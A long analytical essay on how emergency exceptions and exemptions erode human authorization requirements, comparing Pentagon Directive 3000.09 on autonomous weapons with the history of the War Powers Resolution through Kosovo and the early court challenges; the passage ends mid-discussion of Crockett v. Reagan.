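# How emergency exceptions erode human authorization requirements for autonomous force

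## Permission before force, and the exception for emergencies

An authorization requirement is a rule that a named person or body must approve force before anyone uses it. For example, a legislature votes on a war, a group of senior officials clears a new weapon for service, or a captain gives a gunner permission to fire. Most of these rules have an emergency exception, which allows force without approval when there seems to be no time to ask or when waiting seems too dangerous.

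Officials may come to use such an exception routinely, or in situations that its drafters would not have called emergencies, while the wording of the rule stays the same. The longest documented American case concerns war. Under the War Powers Resolution (1973) of the U.S. Congress, a president may send forces into hostilities only after a declaration of war, under a specific statute, or in an emergency created by an attack on the country or its forces. Since 2012, Pentagon policy has required designers to leave room for human judgment over weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, also has exceptions. The question is whether the rule about autonomous weapons is likely to weaken in the same way as the rule about war, and whether better drafting could prevent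 it.

The two rules apply at different levels. Congress approves a war, while the directive's firmest requirement, known as senior review, applies to a weapon program. Top Pentagon officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The directive does not require a person to approve each shot, though many people believe it does. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that the words "human in the loop" were intentionally left out of the document. Michael Horowitz worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive. A duty to have a person approve each shot can still come from other sources, such as the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may fire. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes a 2021 Pentagon press release that, for small unmanned aircraft, attributed the duty to those rules.

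Permission at one level does not grant permission at the others. The military can fight a war that Congress never approved using a weapon that passed every review. Even when a war is fully authorized, troops can use a weapon that no senior official examined.

### Why one person decides and another acts

The classic American argument for separating the power to authorize war from the power to conduct it is about temptation. In *Helvidius Nos. 1, 2, and 4*, essays from 1793, James Madison argued against Alexander Hamilton's view that the power to make war is executive by nature. Madison wrote that war gives the executive an army to direct, a treasury to spend, offices to hand out and glory to collect, so "the trust and the temptation would be too great for any one man". He was thinking of ordinary officeholders, and his argument did not assume they were wicked. In another passage, reprinted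 by Oxford University Press, he held that those who conduct a war cannot be "proper or safe judges" of whether it should begin, continue or end.

This argument does not carry over directly to a single shot, because a gun has no career to advance. The usual reasons for wanting a person involved in that decision are different. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, cites the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argues that a lethal decision is legitimate only if a trained and well-informed human is accountable for it and has enough time to deliberate. DiNapoli also borrows a list of nine jobs that a human may do in an automated process, including correcting errors, taking the blame, protecting the dignity of the people affected, and slowing the process down. Madison might have recognized the last of these, since he called a declaration of war one of the most deliberative acts there is.

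Madison's reasoning fits rather well at the level of the weapon program. A military service that has spent years on a weapon wants to field it. Under the directive, the service submits the weapon for approval by three officials from outside that service: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and an under secretary for either research or acquisition, depending on the stage.

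Rules that require approval before force allow exceptions because approval takes time, and the attacker decides how much time there is. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2015), there is general agreement that a president may use the armed forces to repel an attack on the United States. The long controversy is over sending them into hostile situations abroad without approval from Congress. When the decision is whether to fire a weapon, there may be only a few seconds. DiNapoli describes the Army's C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, whose operator gets only a brief window to certify a target before the weapon fires hundreds of rounds at it. Program reviews take longer, but troops may likewise need a weapon before the reviewers have finished with it. A rule with no exception would sometimes forbid a defense that the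 people who wrote it would have wanted. People would break the rule, probably with good reason, and that would weaken it.

The drawback is that an exception returns the decision to the person the rule restrains, at a moment when that person has most of the facts but is hurried and possibly frightened.

### Autonomous weapons and "the loop"

Under the directive, a weapon system counts as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets", meaning choose and attack them, without further input from its operator. This definition depends on what the human does much more than on the hardware. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, builds on this definition to argue that software that assigns targets to drones should count as an autonomous weapon just as much as the drones do. Others use the term differently, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous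 Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap.

Soldiers, officials and campaigners usually describe the human's part by reference to a "loop", meaning the cycle of decisions that ends in a shot.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) includes "fire and forget" missiles in this category because a person chooses the target and the missile then steers itself there. Under the directive, such weapons are semi-autonomous. An operator who picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a target in the directive's sense, but one who tells the weapon to attack any tank of a certain model has not, so that weapon is autonomous.

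A weapon with a human on the loop can engage without approval while a person supervises and can stop it. The standard example is the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has carried on ships since 1980. As Horowitz describes it, a sailor normally controls the gun directly but switches it to an automatic mode if more missiles or aircraft arrive than a person can track. In that mode, it fires faster than any human could. Under the directive, a supervised weapon like this is still autonomous, so by the official American definition, autonomous weapons have been at sea for more than four decades.

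With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the engagement. Horowitz imagines an air-to-air missile for use where the enemy is jamming communications. A commander authorizes the mission and a pilot launches the missile, which then looks for a target using its own image-recognition software and can't be called back. Mines are a more familiar example, since they go off without anyone approving the particular explosion, although the directive does not cover them.

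The same system can fit more than one of these categories. In DiNapoli's analogy, a driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the loop covers all of driving, but on the loop if it covers only the car's speed and distance from the car ahead. The C-RAM operator is a harder case, because a person presses the button but has so little time to think that some critics consider the human out of the loop. Horowitz and DiNapoli both want to retire these terms but disagree about what should replace them. DiNapoli favors "meaningful human control". Horowitz prefers to speak of human judgment and responsibility, and notes that the US government has consistently opposed DiNapoli's phrase, arguing that it implies more supervision than many existing precision weapons receive.

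The loop terms are still useful for one narrow purpose, which is to distinguish weapons that need a person's approval to fire from weapons that fire unless a person stops them. An exception that moves a weapon from the first group to the second makes a real change, whatever the new arrangement is called. The C-RAM case is also a warning that required approval is worth little if the person has no time to refuse.

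### Waivers and categorical exemptions

Exceptions take two forms, which develop differently over time. An official grants a waiver for an individual case or system, while a categorical exemption applies automatically to a whole class of weapons or uses.

The directive contains both an emergency waiver and standing exemptions. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need", a phrase the directive's glossary does not define, if one of four senior officials requests it. Certain classes of weapon never need senior review. One class consists of supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack, provided that they target objects such as missiles and not people. The Phalanx belongs to this class, so the program is exempt from senior review. Individual shots are also exempt from human approval whenever a sailor selects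 automatic mode.

Each waiver has to be requested and signed, so an outsider with access can count them. Congress now requires notice of every waiver under the directive, including a written account within 30 days of the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, according to the provision's text as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory. An exempt weapon needs no such request, signature or notice. Someone does have to decide that the weapon belongs to the exempt class, and the directive calls for a record of that decision, but this is closer to filing than to getting permission. If waivers are being overused, their number should rise, but an exemption can widen without changing any count, because all it takes is a more generous reading of a phrase like "local defense".

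The attack exception in the War Powers Resolution is closer to the exemption, because the president does not have to apply to anyone for it. The same person who wants to use force decides that there is an emergency.

### Telling erosion from proper use

Erosion, as the word is used from here on, means growth in the use or reach of an exception without any change in the text of the rule. If a legislature votes to widen an exception, it has amended the rule, which may be wise or foolish but happens in the open. A rise in use is also weak evidence taken alone, since a ship that comes under attack twice as often will properly use its automatic mode twice as often. Four measures make the charge of erosion something that a reader can check:

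- How widely officials read the trigger, the condition that must hold before anyone may use the exception. The comparison is between what they accepted as an emergency in the early cases and what they accept later.
- Who decides that the trigger has occurred. It may be someone with no stake in the action, or it may be the person who wants to act.
- When the reasons appear. An emergency rule may reasonably let them come late, and a president has 48 hours under the Resolution to report in writing. The warning sign is after-the-fact justification that goes beyond this: reasons that arrive later than the rule allows, or that change once the force is over.
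- What happens if someone misused the exception. The answer may be a lost command, a lost budget or a court case, or it may be nothing.

A hypothetical ship's standing orders forbid its defensive gun to fire without the captain's approval, except when a missile will strike before the captain can answer. One night, radar picks up five missiles, the nearest twenty seconds away. The watch officer switches the gun to automatic, then switches it back when the sky is clear. The officer immediately logs the time and the radar tracks. In the morning the captain checks the log against the recordings, knowing that fleet command will do the same and has relieved officers for getting this wrong. The exception has worked as its drafters intended, and would have done so even if the ship had needed it every night that week.

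Two years later the orders are identical. Watch officers now leave the gun in automatic for the whole passage through a strait, because a missile could come from the shore at any moment. One afternoon the gun destroys a friendly drone. An officer writes the log entry the next day and cites a hostile track. A week later, after someone has reviewed the recordings, the explanation changes to a general threat in the area. Nobody loses a post. The trigger has widened from a missile in flight to a possible missile, the captain no longer takes part in the decision, the reasons came late and then changed, and the misuse went unpunished. Every officer may have acted in good faith, with each watch going a little further than the one before for a sensible reason.

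Real cases will be messier, and the measures can disagree. Officials might read a trigger very broadly but publish the reading in advance and submit it to an outside check, which is a different problem from a narrow reading that nobody can examine. Broad readings can also be reasonably defended, because drafters cannot foresee every danger and a rule has to adapt. If missiles fired from that shore arrived in six seconds, leaving the gun in automatic might be the only honest way to apply the captain's orders. The first measure alone could not settle whether it was, but the other three would help, since a crew that is adapting in good faith has little reason to change its story afterwards.

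The directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is hard to test because it is vague. A 2018 US government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's primer, calls "appropriate" a flexible term with no fixed level. Allied wording is no more precise. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives the British standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". If commanders exercise less judgment each year, they can say that less has become appropriate, and there is no baseline for checking that claim. Erosion should be easier to see in senior review, where the directive names the officials and the stages.

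A directive's wording can also change without changing its meaning. When the Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023, it removed the word "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon. That could look like a loosening, but as Human Rights Watch (2023) observed, the new text also defines an operator as a person, so the definition covers what it covered before. By contrast, Congress has never amended the War Powers Resolution, which sets fixed periods of 48 hours for a report and sixty days for unapproved hostilities. Any change in its effect since 1973 has therefore come from outside the text.

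## 1973 to 1983: the War Powers Resolution and the loss of its enforcement

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 required a president who went to war alone to stop after about sixty days unless Congress approved. By the end of 1983, a president could in practice continue unless two-thirds of both houses objected. The law's text had not changed, but presidents had learned to report military action in a way that left the deadline in doubt, and the Supreme Court had ruled out the kind of vote Congress had planned to use to bring troops home.

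### A binding list becomes a statement of purpose

The War Powers Resolution grew out of the Vietnam War. President Lyndon Johnson fought the war with the backing of a broadly worded 1964 resolution, though he said in 1967 that he had not thought it necessary. In 1969 the Senate voted 70 to 16 for a nonbinding statement that commitments abroad needed the agreement of both the president and Congress. According to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *War Powers* (1973), the executive ignored the statement, and Richard Nixon then sent forces into Cambodia and Laos without the consent or even the knowledge of Congress.

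The committee responded with a bill that listed the only emergencies in which a president could use force without a specific statute. He could repel an attack on the United States, retaliate for it, or forestall the "direct and imminent threat" of one. He could also repel or forestall an attack on American forces abroad, but not retaliate for it. The committee explained that an attack on a Marine guard at an embassy, for example, should not become a reason to seize the country. The president could rescue Americans in danger overseas if the local government was unable to protect them or was itself the threat. He could generally use emergency force for thirty days, and had to explain in his report how the action fitted the list.

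The list's weakness was that forestalling an attack requires someone to judge that one is coming. The committee admitted that this gave the president "a crucial element of judgment and discretion". As a safeguard, he would have to defend that judgment in writing.

The House bill had no list. The negotiators who merged the two bills kept a shorter version of the Senate's list in section 2(c), but put it under the heading "Purpose and Policy". Of the three grounds it contains, already described, the only emergency is an attack on the country, its territories or its forces. Read literally, this is stricter than the Senate's list, since it leaves out rescue, retaliation and attacks that have not yet happened. But as the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Deschler's Precedents, Volume 3*, an official compilation of House practice, points out, no later section refers to 2(c), and the negotiators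 told Congress that the later sections were "not dependent upon" its language. A president who acts on some other ground owes Congress the same report, and faces the same deadline, as one who is repelling an invasion.

One argument for the compromise was that it avoided the hard question of whether an ordinary statute can define the president's constitutional powers, since the clause only described them. But the compromise also meant that the emergency exception no longer had a binding trigger.

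### The duties and the deadline

Section 3 of the War Powers Resolution requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities, and regularly afterwards. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House committee took this to mean that the president himself had to ask members for advice while the decision was still pending, and that merely telling them about a decision would not count. The House bill also named the leadership and the relevant committees as those he had to consult, but the negotiators removed that detail to allow more flexibility.

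Section 4 covers reports. Without a declaration of war, the president must write to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces:

- into hostilities, or into a situation where the circumstances clearly indicate imminent involvement in them (section 4(a)(1));
- into foreign territory, airspace or waters "while equipped for combat", apart from supply, replacement, repair and training (section 4(a)(2));
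- in numbers that "substantially enlarge" a combat-equipped force already in a foreign country (section 4(a)(3)).

Each report must give the circumstances, the legal authority, and the estimated scope and duration. The president does not have to state which of these situations he is reporting. This gap became important because only hostilities carry a deadline.

Section 5(b) sets a 60-day limit that runs from the day the president submits a report of hostilities, or from the day one was due if that is earlier. Suppose forces start fighting on March 1 and the president sends no report. One was due on March 3, so he must end the operation by May 2 unless Congress has declared war, authorized the operation or extended the period, or cannot physically meet because of an attack on the country. He can take up to thirty more days if he certifies that the troops' safety requires it, but only while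 he is withdrawing them. The operation has to end if Congress does nothing, so members do not have to vote against it.

Section 5(c) let Congress order the troops home at any time by concurrent resolution, which takes a simple majority in each house and does not go to the president.

During the Vietnam War, a federal appeals court treated military spending bills and the extension of the draft as implied congressional approval of the war. Section 8(a) of the Resolution rules out that defense. Nobody may infer authority for hostilities from a spending law, or any other law, unless that law specifically authorizes them and states that it is meant to satisfy the Resolution. The same rule applies to treaties. The Senate committee cited a later ruling by Judge Charles Wyzanski, who reasoned that spending votes are poor evidence of consent because a member who opposes a war may still vote, "in pity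 and piety", to supply soldiers already under fire.

The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) treats the sixty-day deadline mainly as a window in which Congress can authorize something that otherwise lacks authority. Some readers instead take it as permission for a president to fight anyone for any reason for sixty days. The report notes that this is hard to reconcile with section 2(c), and with section 8(d), which says the law gives the president no power he did not already have. The permissive reading has survived partly because the only limits on the first day of a war are in the purpose clause.

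Section 5 depends on the word "hostilities", which the law does not define. The House drafters chose it over "armed conflict" because they thought it broader. They explained in their committee report that it included a confrontation in which nobody had fired but there was "a clear and present danger of armed conflict". Administrations from 1975 onward have read the word much more narrowly.

### Nixon's veto

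Nixon vetoed the bill on October 24, 1973. He argued that Congress was trying to take away, by ordinary legislation, powers that presidents had exercised for almost two hundred years, and that only a constitutional amendment could do that. He objected in particular to the concurrent resolution, which denied the president his part in approving legislation, and to the deadline, which was designed to end his powers without any "overt Congressional action".

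Nixon also argued that the law was dangerous because it would have "vastly complicated or even made impossible" the American response to the Berlin crisis of 1961, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and later emergencies in the Congo and Jordan. But McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser during the missile crisis, had already testified that a law like the Senate's bill would not have sharply affected how Kennedy's team handled it. The committee had made a similar point about Jordan, where Nixon had moved ships through international waters, which the Senate bill would still have allowed. Nixon also assumed that section 2(c) was a binding list, which the negotiators had been careful to deny.

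On November 7, 1973, Congress overrode Nixon's veto of the War Powers Resolution by 284 to 135 in the House and 75 to 18 in the Senate. The House cleared the required two-thirds by four votes. It had approved the same text in October by 238 to 123, a little short of two-thirds.

### Reports that leave the deadline in doubt

A president who reports hostilities under section 4(a)(1) records the start of the sixty-day limit. If he reports a deployment of combat-equipped troops, no deadline follows. If he doesn't name a subsection, others have to work out which kind of report he has made. The drafters foresaw that a president might not report at all, so they also made the limit run from the day a report "is required to be submitted", but they didn't assign anyone to declare that this day had come.

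Gerald Ford sent the earliest reports in the spring of 1975, as South Vietnam collapsed. His adviser Jack Marsh (1975) recommended reporting a sealift of refugees under section 4(a)(2), which covers combat-equipped forces. Ford's April 30 letter on the evacuation of Saigon describes fighter aircraft suppressing anti-aircraft fire and ground troops who "on occasion returned fire". Most people would call that hostilities, but the letter referred only to section 4 in general.

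Two weeks later Ford did name the subsection, in the White House's *Text of a Letter to the Speaker and the President Pro Tem* (1975), which gave Congress his account of the *Mayaguez* incident. On May 12 Cambodian patrol boats fired on the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship, and seized it with its crew. American aircraft fired warning shots across the ship's bow early on May 13, Washington time, and later destroyed three patrol boats and damaged four. On May 14 Marines assaulted the island of Koh Tang, where Ford thought the Cambodians might be holding the crew, while other Marines boarded the ship. Navy aircraft struck a military airfield at Ream and other targets on the mainland. By about 11:30 that night the whole crew was safe aboard an American warship.

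In his letter of May 15, Ford wrote that he was reporting out of a desire to keep Congress informed and "taking note of Section 4(a)(1)". He cited only his constitutional powers as authority for the operation, and added that the forces had begun to withdraw. He had therefore reported hostilities on time and under the section that starts the 60-day clock. But the operation was almost over by then, so the case doesn't show what he would have done at the deadline.

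The Mayaguez operation fits the rest of the law less well. A merchant ship is not American territory or part of the armed forces, so its seizure was not one of the emergencies in section 2(c), although Cambodian gunfire had slightly damaged two of the aircraft searching for it. The Senate's original list would have covered a rescue, but bombing a mainland airfield might have gone beyond one, since the committee wanted rescuers to pursue only a safe evacuation. Ford said the strikes kept Cambodian reinforcements away. A White House briefing paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library describes consultations between the president's staff and congressional leaders, and states that they would have taken place even without the law. The House committee had wanted the president to consult Congress in person.

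Congress was not inclined to complain. Representative William Broomfield said that the White House had "adhered scrupulously" to the law, and Senator Howard Baker thought that the precedent would serve the nation well, according to reactions that the White House collected, which are also in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library.

The precedent became clear in August 1976, when Ford's White House counsel, Philip Buchen, advised against challenging the Resolution in court. He saw no need to, because he considered the existing practice "neither cumbersome nor unseemly." The president told Congress what he was doing and mentioned the Resolution, but formally relied only on his constitutional powers. Buchen considered the deadline a more serious problem, but thought it could wait until a president wanted to continue fighting after Congress had refused to approve.

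Later presidents kept the practice but stopped citing the subsection. They usually say they are reporting "consistent with the War Powers Resolution". Reporting "under" the resolution would accept that it applies, whereas "consistent with" leaves open the possibility that the president is reporting only as a courtesy. Without a cited subsection, Congress cannot be sure that he has admitted to hostilities. According to the former State Department official Todd Buchwald, quoted in *War Powers Resolution Reporting* (Bridgeman 2020), the Reagan administration used the phrase to keep at least a nominal doubt about whether the sixty days had begun.

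Tess Bridgeman's study covers all 105 unclassified 48-hour reports up to the end of 2019. Only the *Mayaguez* report cites section 4(a)(1). Even using the executive branch's own narrow interpretation of hostilities, her team found that 38 reports described actual or imminent hostilities. By that standard, the deadline should have started 38 times. The Congressional Research Service gives a higher total, 168 reports by March 2017, probably because it includes the follow-up reports that the law requires at least every six months. It also finds only one that cites 4(a)(1).

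The number of reports has kept rising. The War Powers Resolution Reporting Project's *Methodology*, which describes the database behind Bridgeman's study, put it at more than 120 by July 2025 and noted that presidents still rarely name a subsection. The project has since added reports from 2026 on Ecuador and Iran. Its researchers again had to infer hostilities from the description in the Iran report of March 2, 2026.

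In 17 of the 38 cases the fighting lasted no more than a day or two, so the deadline made no difference. In 19 of the other 21, the president said only that the operation would last as long as the mission did. The law does not require another report for six months, roughly four months after the deadline. A member of Congress who relied on these documents could not have told when the sixty days ended or whether the troops were still fighting then.

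Presidents have mostly sent the reports. That matters because Nixon and Johnson had hidden whole campaigns from Congress. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, concludes that the law has functioned mainly as "a minimal reporting framework", which seems about right for the reports themselves. Bridgeman raises a more hopeful possibility. Up to 2019, each major war since Vietnam had begun with some form of authorization from Congress, and the threat of the deadline may be one reason presidents asked for it. She acknowledges that the reports alone cannot show this. Presidents may have wanted votes for a large war anyway, to share the blame.

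### The Justice Department's opinion and the Lebanon bargain

Nixon's objection to the deadline did not become the settled view of the executive branch. In a passage that Bridgeman quotes, the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office whose legal opinions bind the executive branch, advised the Carter administration in 1980 that Congress could, "as a general constitutional matter", set a sixty-day deadline for military action. It reasoned that the limit requires the president to persuade Congress that the operation is still needed, and that the extra thirty days give him enough flexibility to protect his troops. This is strong evidence that the deadline is valid, because the president's own lawyers had an incentive to reach the opposite conclusion. The word "general" left room for exceptions, and some later administrations have argued that the limit would be unconstitutional in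 particular situations.

By 1980 the executive branch had accepted the deadline in principle, but presidents were reporting in a way that made it hard to apply. Ronald Reagan continued this practice when he sent Marines to Lebanon in 1982 as part of a multinational peacekeeping force in Beirut and did not report them under section 4(a)(1). The mission arguably did not involve hostilities when it began, but during 1983 it came to look as if it did, and on August 29 Marines died in the fighting around their positions.

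In the Multinational Force in Lebanon Resolution, which Reagan signed in October, Congress set the date itself, declaring that section 4(a)(1) had become operative on August 29. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has made such a finding only this once. The sixty days would have run out at the end of October, but the same law authorized the Marines to stay for eighteen months, and Reagan said in a signing statement that he did not concede that the deadline could bind him. PBS's *Congress hasn't officially declared war since WWII* stresses that he agreed to any authorization only after Americans had been killed. Later that October, a truck bomb killed 241 American servicemen at their barracks in Beirut, and Reagan pulled the Marines out early in 1984, more than a year before the authorization expired.

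Congress established that the sixty days could start without a president's admission, while Reagan obtained nine times as long as the law allowed and kept his constitutional objection. But Congress had made its finding in a statute, so if Reagan had vetoed it, Congress would have needed two-thirds of both houses just to put the date on record.

### INS v. Chadha

By the time of the Lebanon bargain, Congress had lost its easier method of enforcing the War Powers Resolution. In June 1983 the Supreme Court decided *INS v. Chadha*, a case about deportation. Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge had let him stay in the United States. Under immigration law, either house of Congress could cancel such a decision by passing a resolution. The House did so, and Chadha sued.

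This device, the legislative veto, was common. Congress would hand a power to the executive but keep the right to reverse particular uses of it without passing a new law. The Court rejected it, in four steps:

1. The Constitution lays down one procedure for making law. Both houses must pass the same measure, and they must then present it to the president to sign or veto.
2. This procedure applies to any action that is legislative in substance, whatever Congress calls it. An action is legislative if it changes the legal rights or duties of people outside Congress.
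3. The House's resolution did that. Chadha had a right to stay before the vote and faced deportation after it.
4. The House had acted without the Senate and without presenting anything to the president, so its resolution had no legal effect.

Section 5(c) of the Resolution has the same flaw as the veto struck down in *Chadha*, though that case did not concern war. A concurrent resolution meets the requirement that both houses pass a measure, but it never goes to the president, even though it is supposed to legally oblige him to withdraw troops. Two weeks after *Chadha*, the Court affirmed, without a full opinion, a lower court's ruling against a two-house veto of agency rules. Justice Byron White, who dissented in *Chadha*, counted the Resolution among nearly two hundred laws with provisions at risk. No court has struck down section 5(c), but hardly anyone expects a president to obey an order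 under it.

One can argue that war is different, because Chadha's case concerned a power that Congress had given away and wanted to control, while section 5(c) concerns a war that Congress never approved. If the president had no authority to fight, a vote to stop him changes no rights. This is a good argument on its own terms, but Congress would need a court willing to hear it, and the courts have mostly declined to decide war powers disputes. Buchen had foreseen this kind of stalemate in 1976, when he wrote that the White House wanted to challenge legislative vetoes but would have to wait until it defied one and someone sued. The case came instead from Chadha's deportation.

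The ruling in *Chadha* did not affect the deadline, which Congress had enacted by the ordinary procedure, overriding the president's veto. Section 9 of the Resolution also provides that if one part is invalid, the rest stands. Bridgeman, Pomper and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Roundtable*, nevertheless count *Chadha* among the developments that most weakened the law, partly because it left a lingering impression that the other provisions were unsound too. Bridgeman and Pomper consider that impression mistaken.

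Later in 1983 Congress created a replacement for section 5(c). Senators could now use a fast procedure to force a vote on a joint resolution ordering troops home, but House members could not. A joint resolution satisfies *Chadha* because it becomes law in the ordinary way. That also means the president, who has presumably chosen the war, can veto the resolution.

With every member voting, a concurrent resolution would have needed 51 senators and 218 representatives, while overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. A president can therefore continue an unapproved war with the support of 34 senators, even if every other member of Congress wants it to end. In 2019, Donald Trump vetoed a resolution against American involvement in Yemen that majorities in both houses had passed, and the involvement continued. Oliver Ellsworth argued at the Constitutional Convention of 1787 that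 it "should be more easy to get out of war, than into it", but wars that presidents start alone are now harder to get out of than into.

Congress can still refuse to fund a war, and because a spending bill needs both houses, a simple majority in either one can withhold money without facing a veto. In practice this runs into Wyzanski's problem, since the same money feeds and arms soldiers in the field. The Pentagon can also often fight for months on funds Congress has already approved. After 1983, the 60-day limit was the only provision left that could require a president to stop without a further vote. It applied only to hostilities, and the executive branch could offer its own definition of that term.

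## 1983 to 2011: how "hostilities" came to exclude low-risk force

In 1975, less than two years after the War Powers Resolution became law, Congress asked the executive branch to define "hostilities". Monroe Leigh and Martin Hoffmann, the top lawyers at the State and Defense Departments, replied that the word meant American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire with opposing units of hostile forces". The House committee behind the law had meant the word to include a confrontation in which nobody had fired, but the lawyers' definition required shooting, apparently by both sides.

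In 1980 the Office of Legal Counsel endorsed this definition in the same opinion that accepted the 60-day limit as generally constitutional. The office thought that "sporadic" attacks on American forces abroad need not count as hostilities, because the law was mainly about full military engagements. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser under Barack Obama, built on both documents in his Senate testimony, *Libya and War Powers* (Koh 2011), which is the fullest account of how the executive branch came to interpret "hostilities".

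The definition made little difference while operations were short. In October 1983 Ronald Reagan landed about 1,900 troops on the Caribbean island of Grenada, where nearly twenty of them died. The House voted 403 to 23, and the Senate 64 to 20, to declare that the sixty days had begun. But the votes were on separate bills, neither of which became law, and the combat troops left before the deadline.

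### The tanker war, 1987 to 1988

In May 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, an Iraqi aircraft fired on the USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 American sailors. Reagan still went ahead with a plan to put Kuwaiti oil tankers under the American flag and escort them through the Gulf. The Navy's force there grew to eleven major warships, six minesweepers and more than a dozen patrol boats. In July an escorted tanker, the *Bridgeton*, hit a mine. In August another mine damaged a ship under American charter, and a Navy fighter fired two missiles at an Iranian plane that seemed threatening. Reagan reported none of these summer incidents under the Resolution. He began reporting in September and had sent six reports by July 1988, but he did not admit hostilities in any of them.

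His administration argued that these were isolated incidents in which American forces had defended themselves, not hostilities. If a clash in September and another in April are separate events, each ends within a day, well before the sixty-day deadline, but if they belong to one operation, the second falls in its seventh month. In March 1988 the State Department also told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that whether hostilities existed had to be decided by "the threat to U.S. forces at the time". The Pentagon was by then giving sailors in the Gulf extra pay for "imminent danger", but the administration said that the standard for danger pay was broader than the one for hostilities.

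This argument has some merit, since a navy can escort merchant ships without being at war, and nobody knew after each mine whether there would be another. But the escort policy continued between attacks. The Resolution also covers situations where the circumstances clearly indicate imminent involvement in hostilities, which seems to describe escorting tankers through mined waters past a country that had already fired on shipping.

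In September 1987 the Senate voted 50 to 41 to set aside an amendment applying the Resolution to the Gulf, and it blocked two later attempts on procedural grounds. It passed a substitute that would have required a report from the president and then a fast vote, but the House did not take it up. Reagan told reporters that he was complying with part of the Resolution, "although we do not call it that". Some members thought the Resolution was working anyway, because he had started to consult them.

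Later presidents have also counted attacks on the same enemy as separate events. *Efforts to Circumvent the War Powers Resolution and the Meaning of "Hostilities"* (2026), written for the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying group, lists this among the main ways of avoiding the deadline and notes that critics call it "salami slicing".

### Somalia and Kosovo

In December 1992 George H. W. Bush sent troops to Somalia to protect food deliveries from armed gangs. By May 1993 the United Nations was running the operation and only about 4,000 Americans remained. On June 5 attackers killed 23 Pakistani peacekeepers. American forces then joined the UN's campaign against Mohamed Farah Aidid, the faction leader it held responsible. Bill Clinton sent Congress reports of air and ground attacks in June and July.

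Representative Benjamin Gilman and Senator Jesse Helms, the senior Republicans on the two foreign affairs committees, asked about the deadline. Wendy Sherman, an assistant secretary of state, answered that no administration had thought that "intermittent military engagements" required a withdrawal, whether or not they were hostilities, because the law was meant for sustained fighting. This went further than the argument about the Gulf, when Reagan's lawyers had denied that there were hostilities. Sherman allowed that there might be hostilities but still denied that the deadline applied. The law's text makes no exception for intermittent fighting. Gilman said that August 4, sixty days after the June attack, might be remembered as the day the War Powers Resolution died.

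Both houses voted in 1993 to authorize the mission in Somalia, but they passed different versions and never reconciled them. By the fall, ground combat had killed more than two dozen American soldiers. Clinton promised in October to have most of the troops out by March 31, 1994, and Congress cut off money for military operations in Somalia after that date. So the power of the purse worked, but Congress used it only after the deaths and with a date the president had already chosen.

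In March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its government's violence against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. The campaign was too sustained to be called intermittent. It lasted 78 days and included more than 14,000 strike sorties. The United States supplied two-thirds of the aircraft and delivered over 23,000 weapons, and Yugoslav forces fired more than 700 missiles at NATO planes.

On April 28 the House of Representatives voted four times on the war. It voted 427 to 2 against declaring war and 290 to 139 against ordering a withdrawal. It also voted to bar money for ground troops unless Congress authorized them. The Senate had already passed a resolution supporting the air campaign, but it failed in the House on a 213 to 213 tie. Three weeks later Congress passed an emergency spending law with billions of dollars for the operation.

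The sixtieth day after Clinton's report was May 25, and the bombing continued into June. Clinton's lawyers at the Office of Legal Counsel had advised in May 1999 that the spending law counted as authorization to continue past sixty days, and they explained their reasoning in a formal opinion nineteen months later (Office of Legal Counsel, 2000). The legal site Lawfare notes that Congress had declined to authorize the war but had funded it.

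Section 8(a) of the Resolution was meant to prevent the inference that Congress authorizes a war by funding it. In the opinion's favor, one Congress cannot bind the next, so the 1999 Congress could approve a war in any form, and the money was specifically for Kosovo, unlike the general defense bills of the Vietnam years. But Congress could be expected to say so if it meant to drop a rule about how it gives consent, and the House had just failed to agree on supporting the air campaign. Many members presumably voted for the money because pilots were already flying missions.

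The opinion did not dispute that the bombing counted as hostilities, and its title refers to "continuing hostilities" in Kosovo. So in 1999, government lawyers still accepted that a large air war with no ground invasion could start the War Powers Resolution's 60-day clock.

### Why the courts did not settle it

Members of Congress repeatedly asked judges to decide what counted as hostilities, and judges refused on three main grounds. Standing requires the person suing to have suffered a concrete, personal injury. The political question doctrine leaves some decisions to the elected branches. Ripeness requires a dispute to have developed far enough for a court to resolve it, which in war cases has meant a real conflict between Congress and the president.

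*Crockett v. Reagan* began in 1981, when eleven members of Congress sued over military advisers Reagan had sent to El Salvador. The administration said the advisers carried only sidearms and would stay away from combat. Eventually 29 members were suing, and another 29 asked to join the case on the administration's side, arguing that Congress could vote to end the aid. In October 1982 Judge Joyce Hens Green dismissed the suit. She held that the "subtleties of fact-finding" about conditions in El Salvador belonged to the political branches, but said a court might be able to recognize hostilities in a clearer case.

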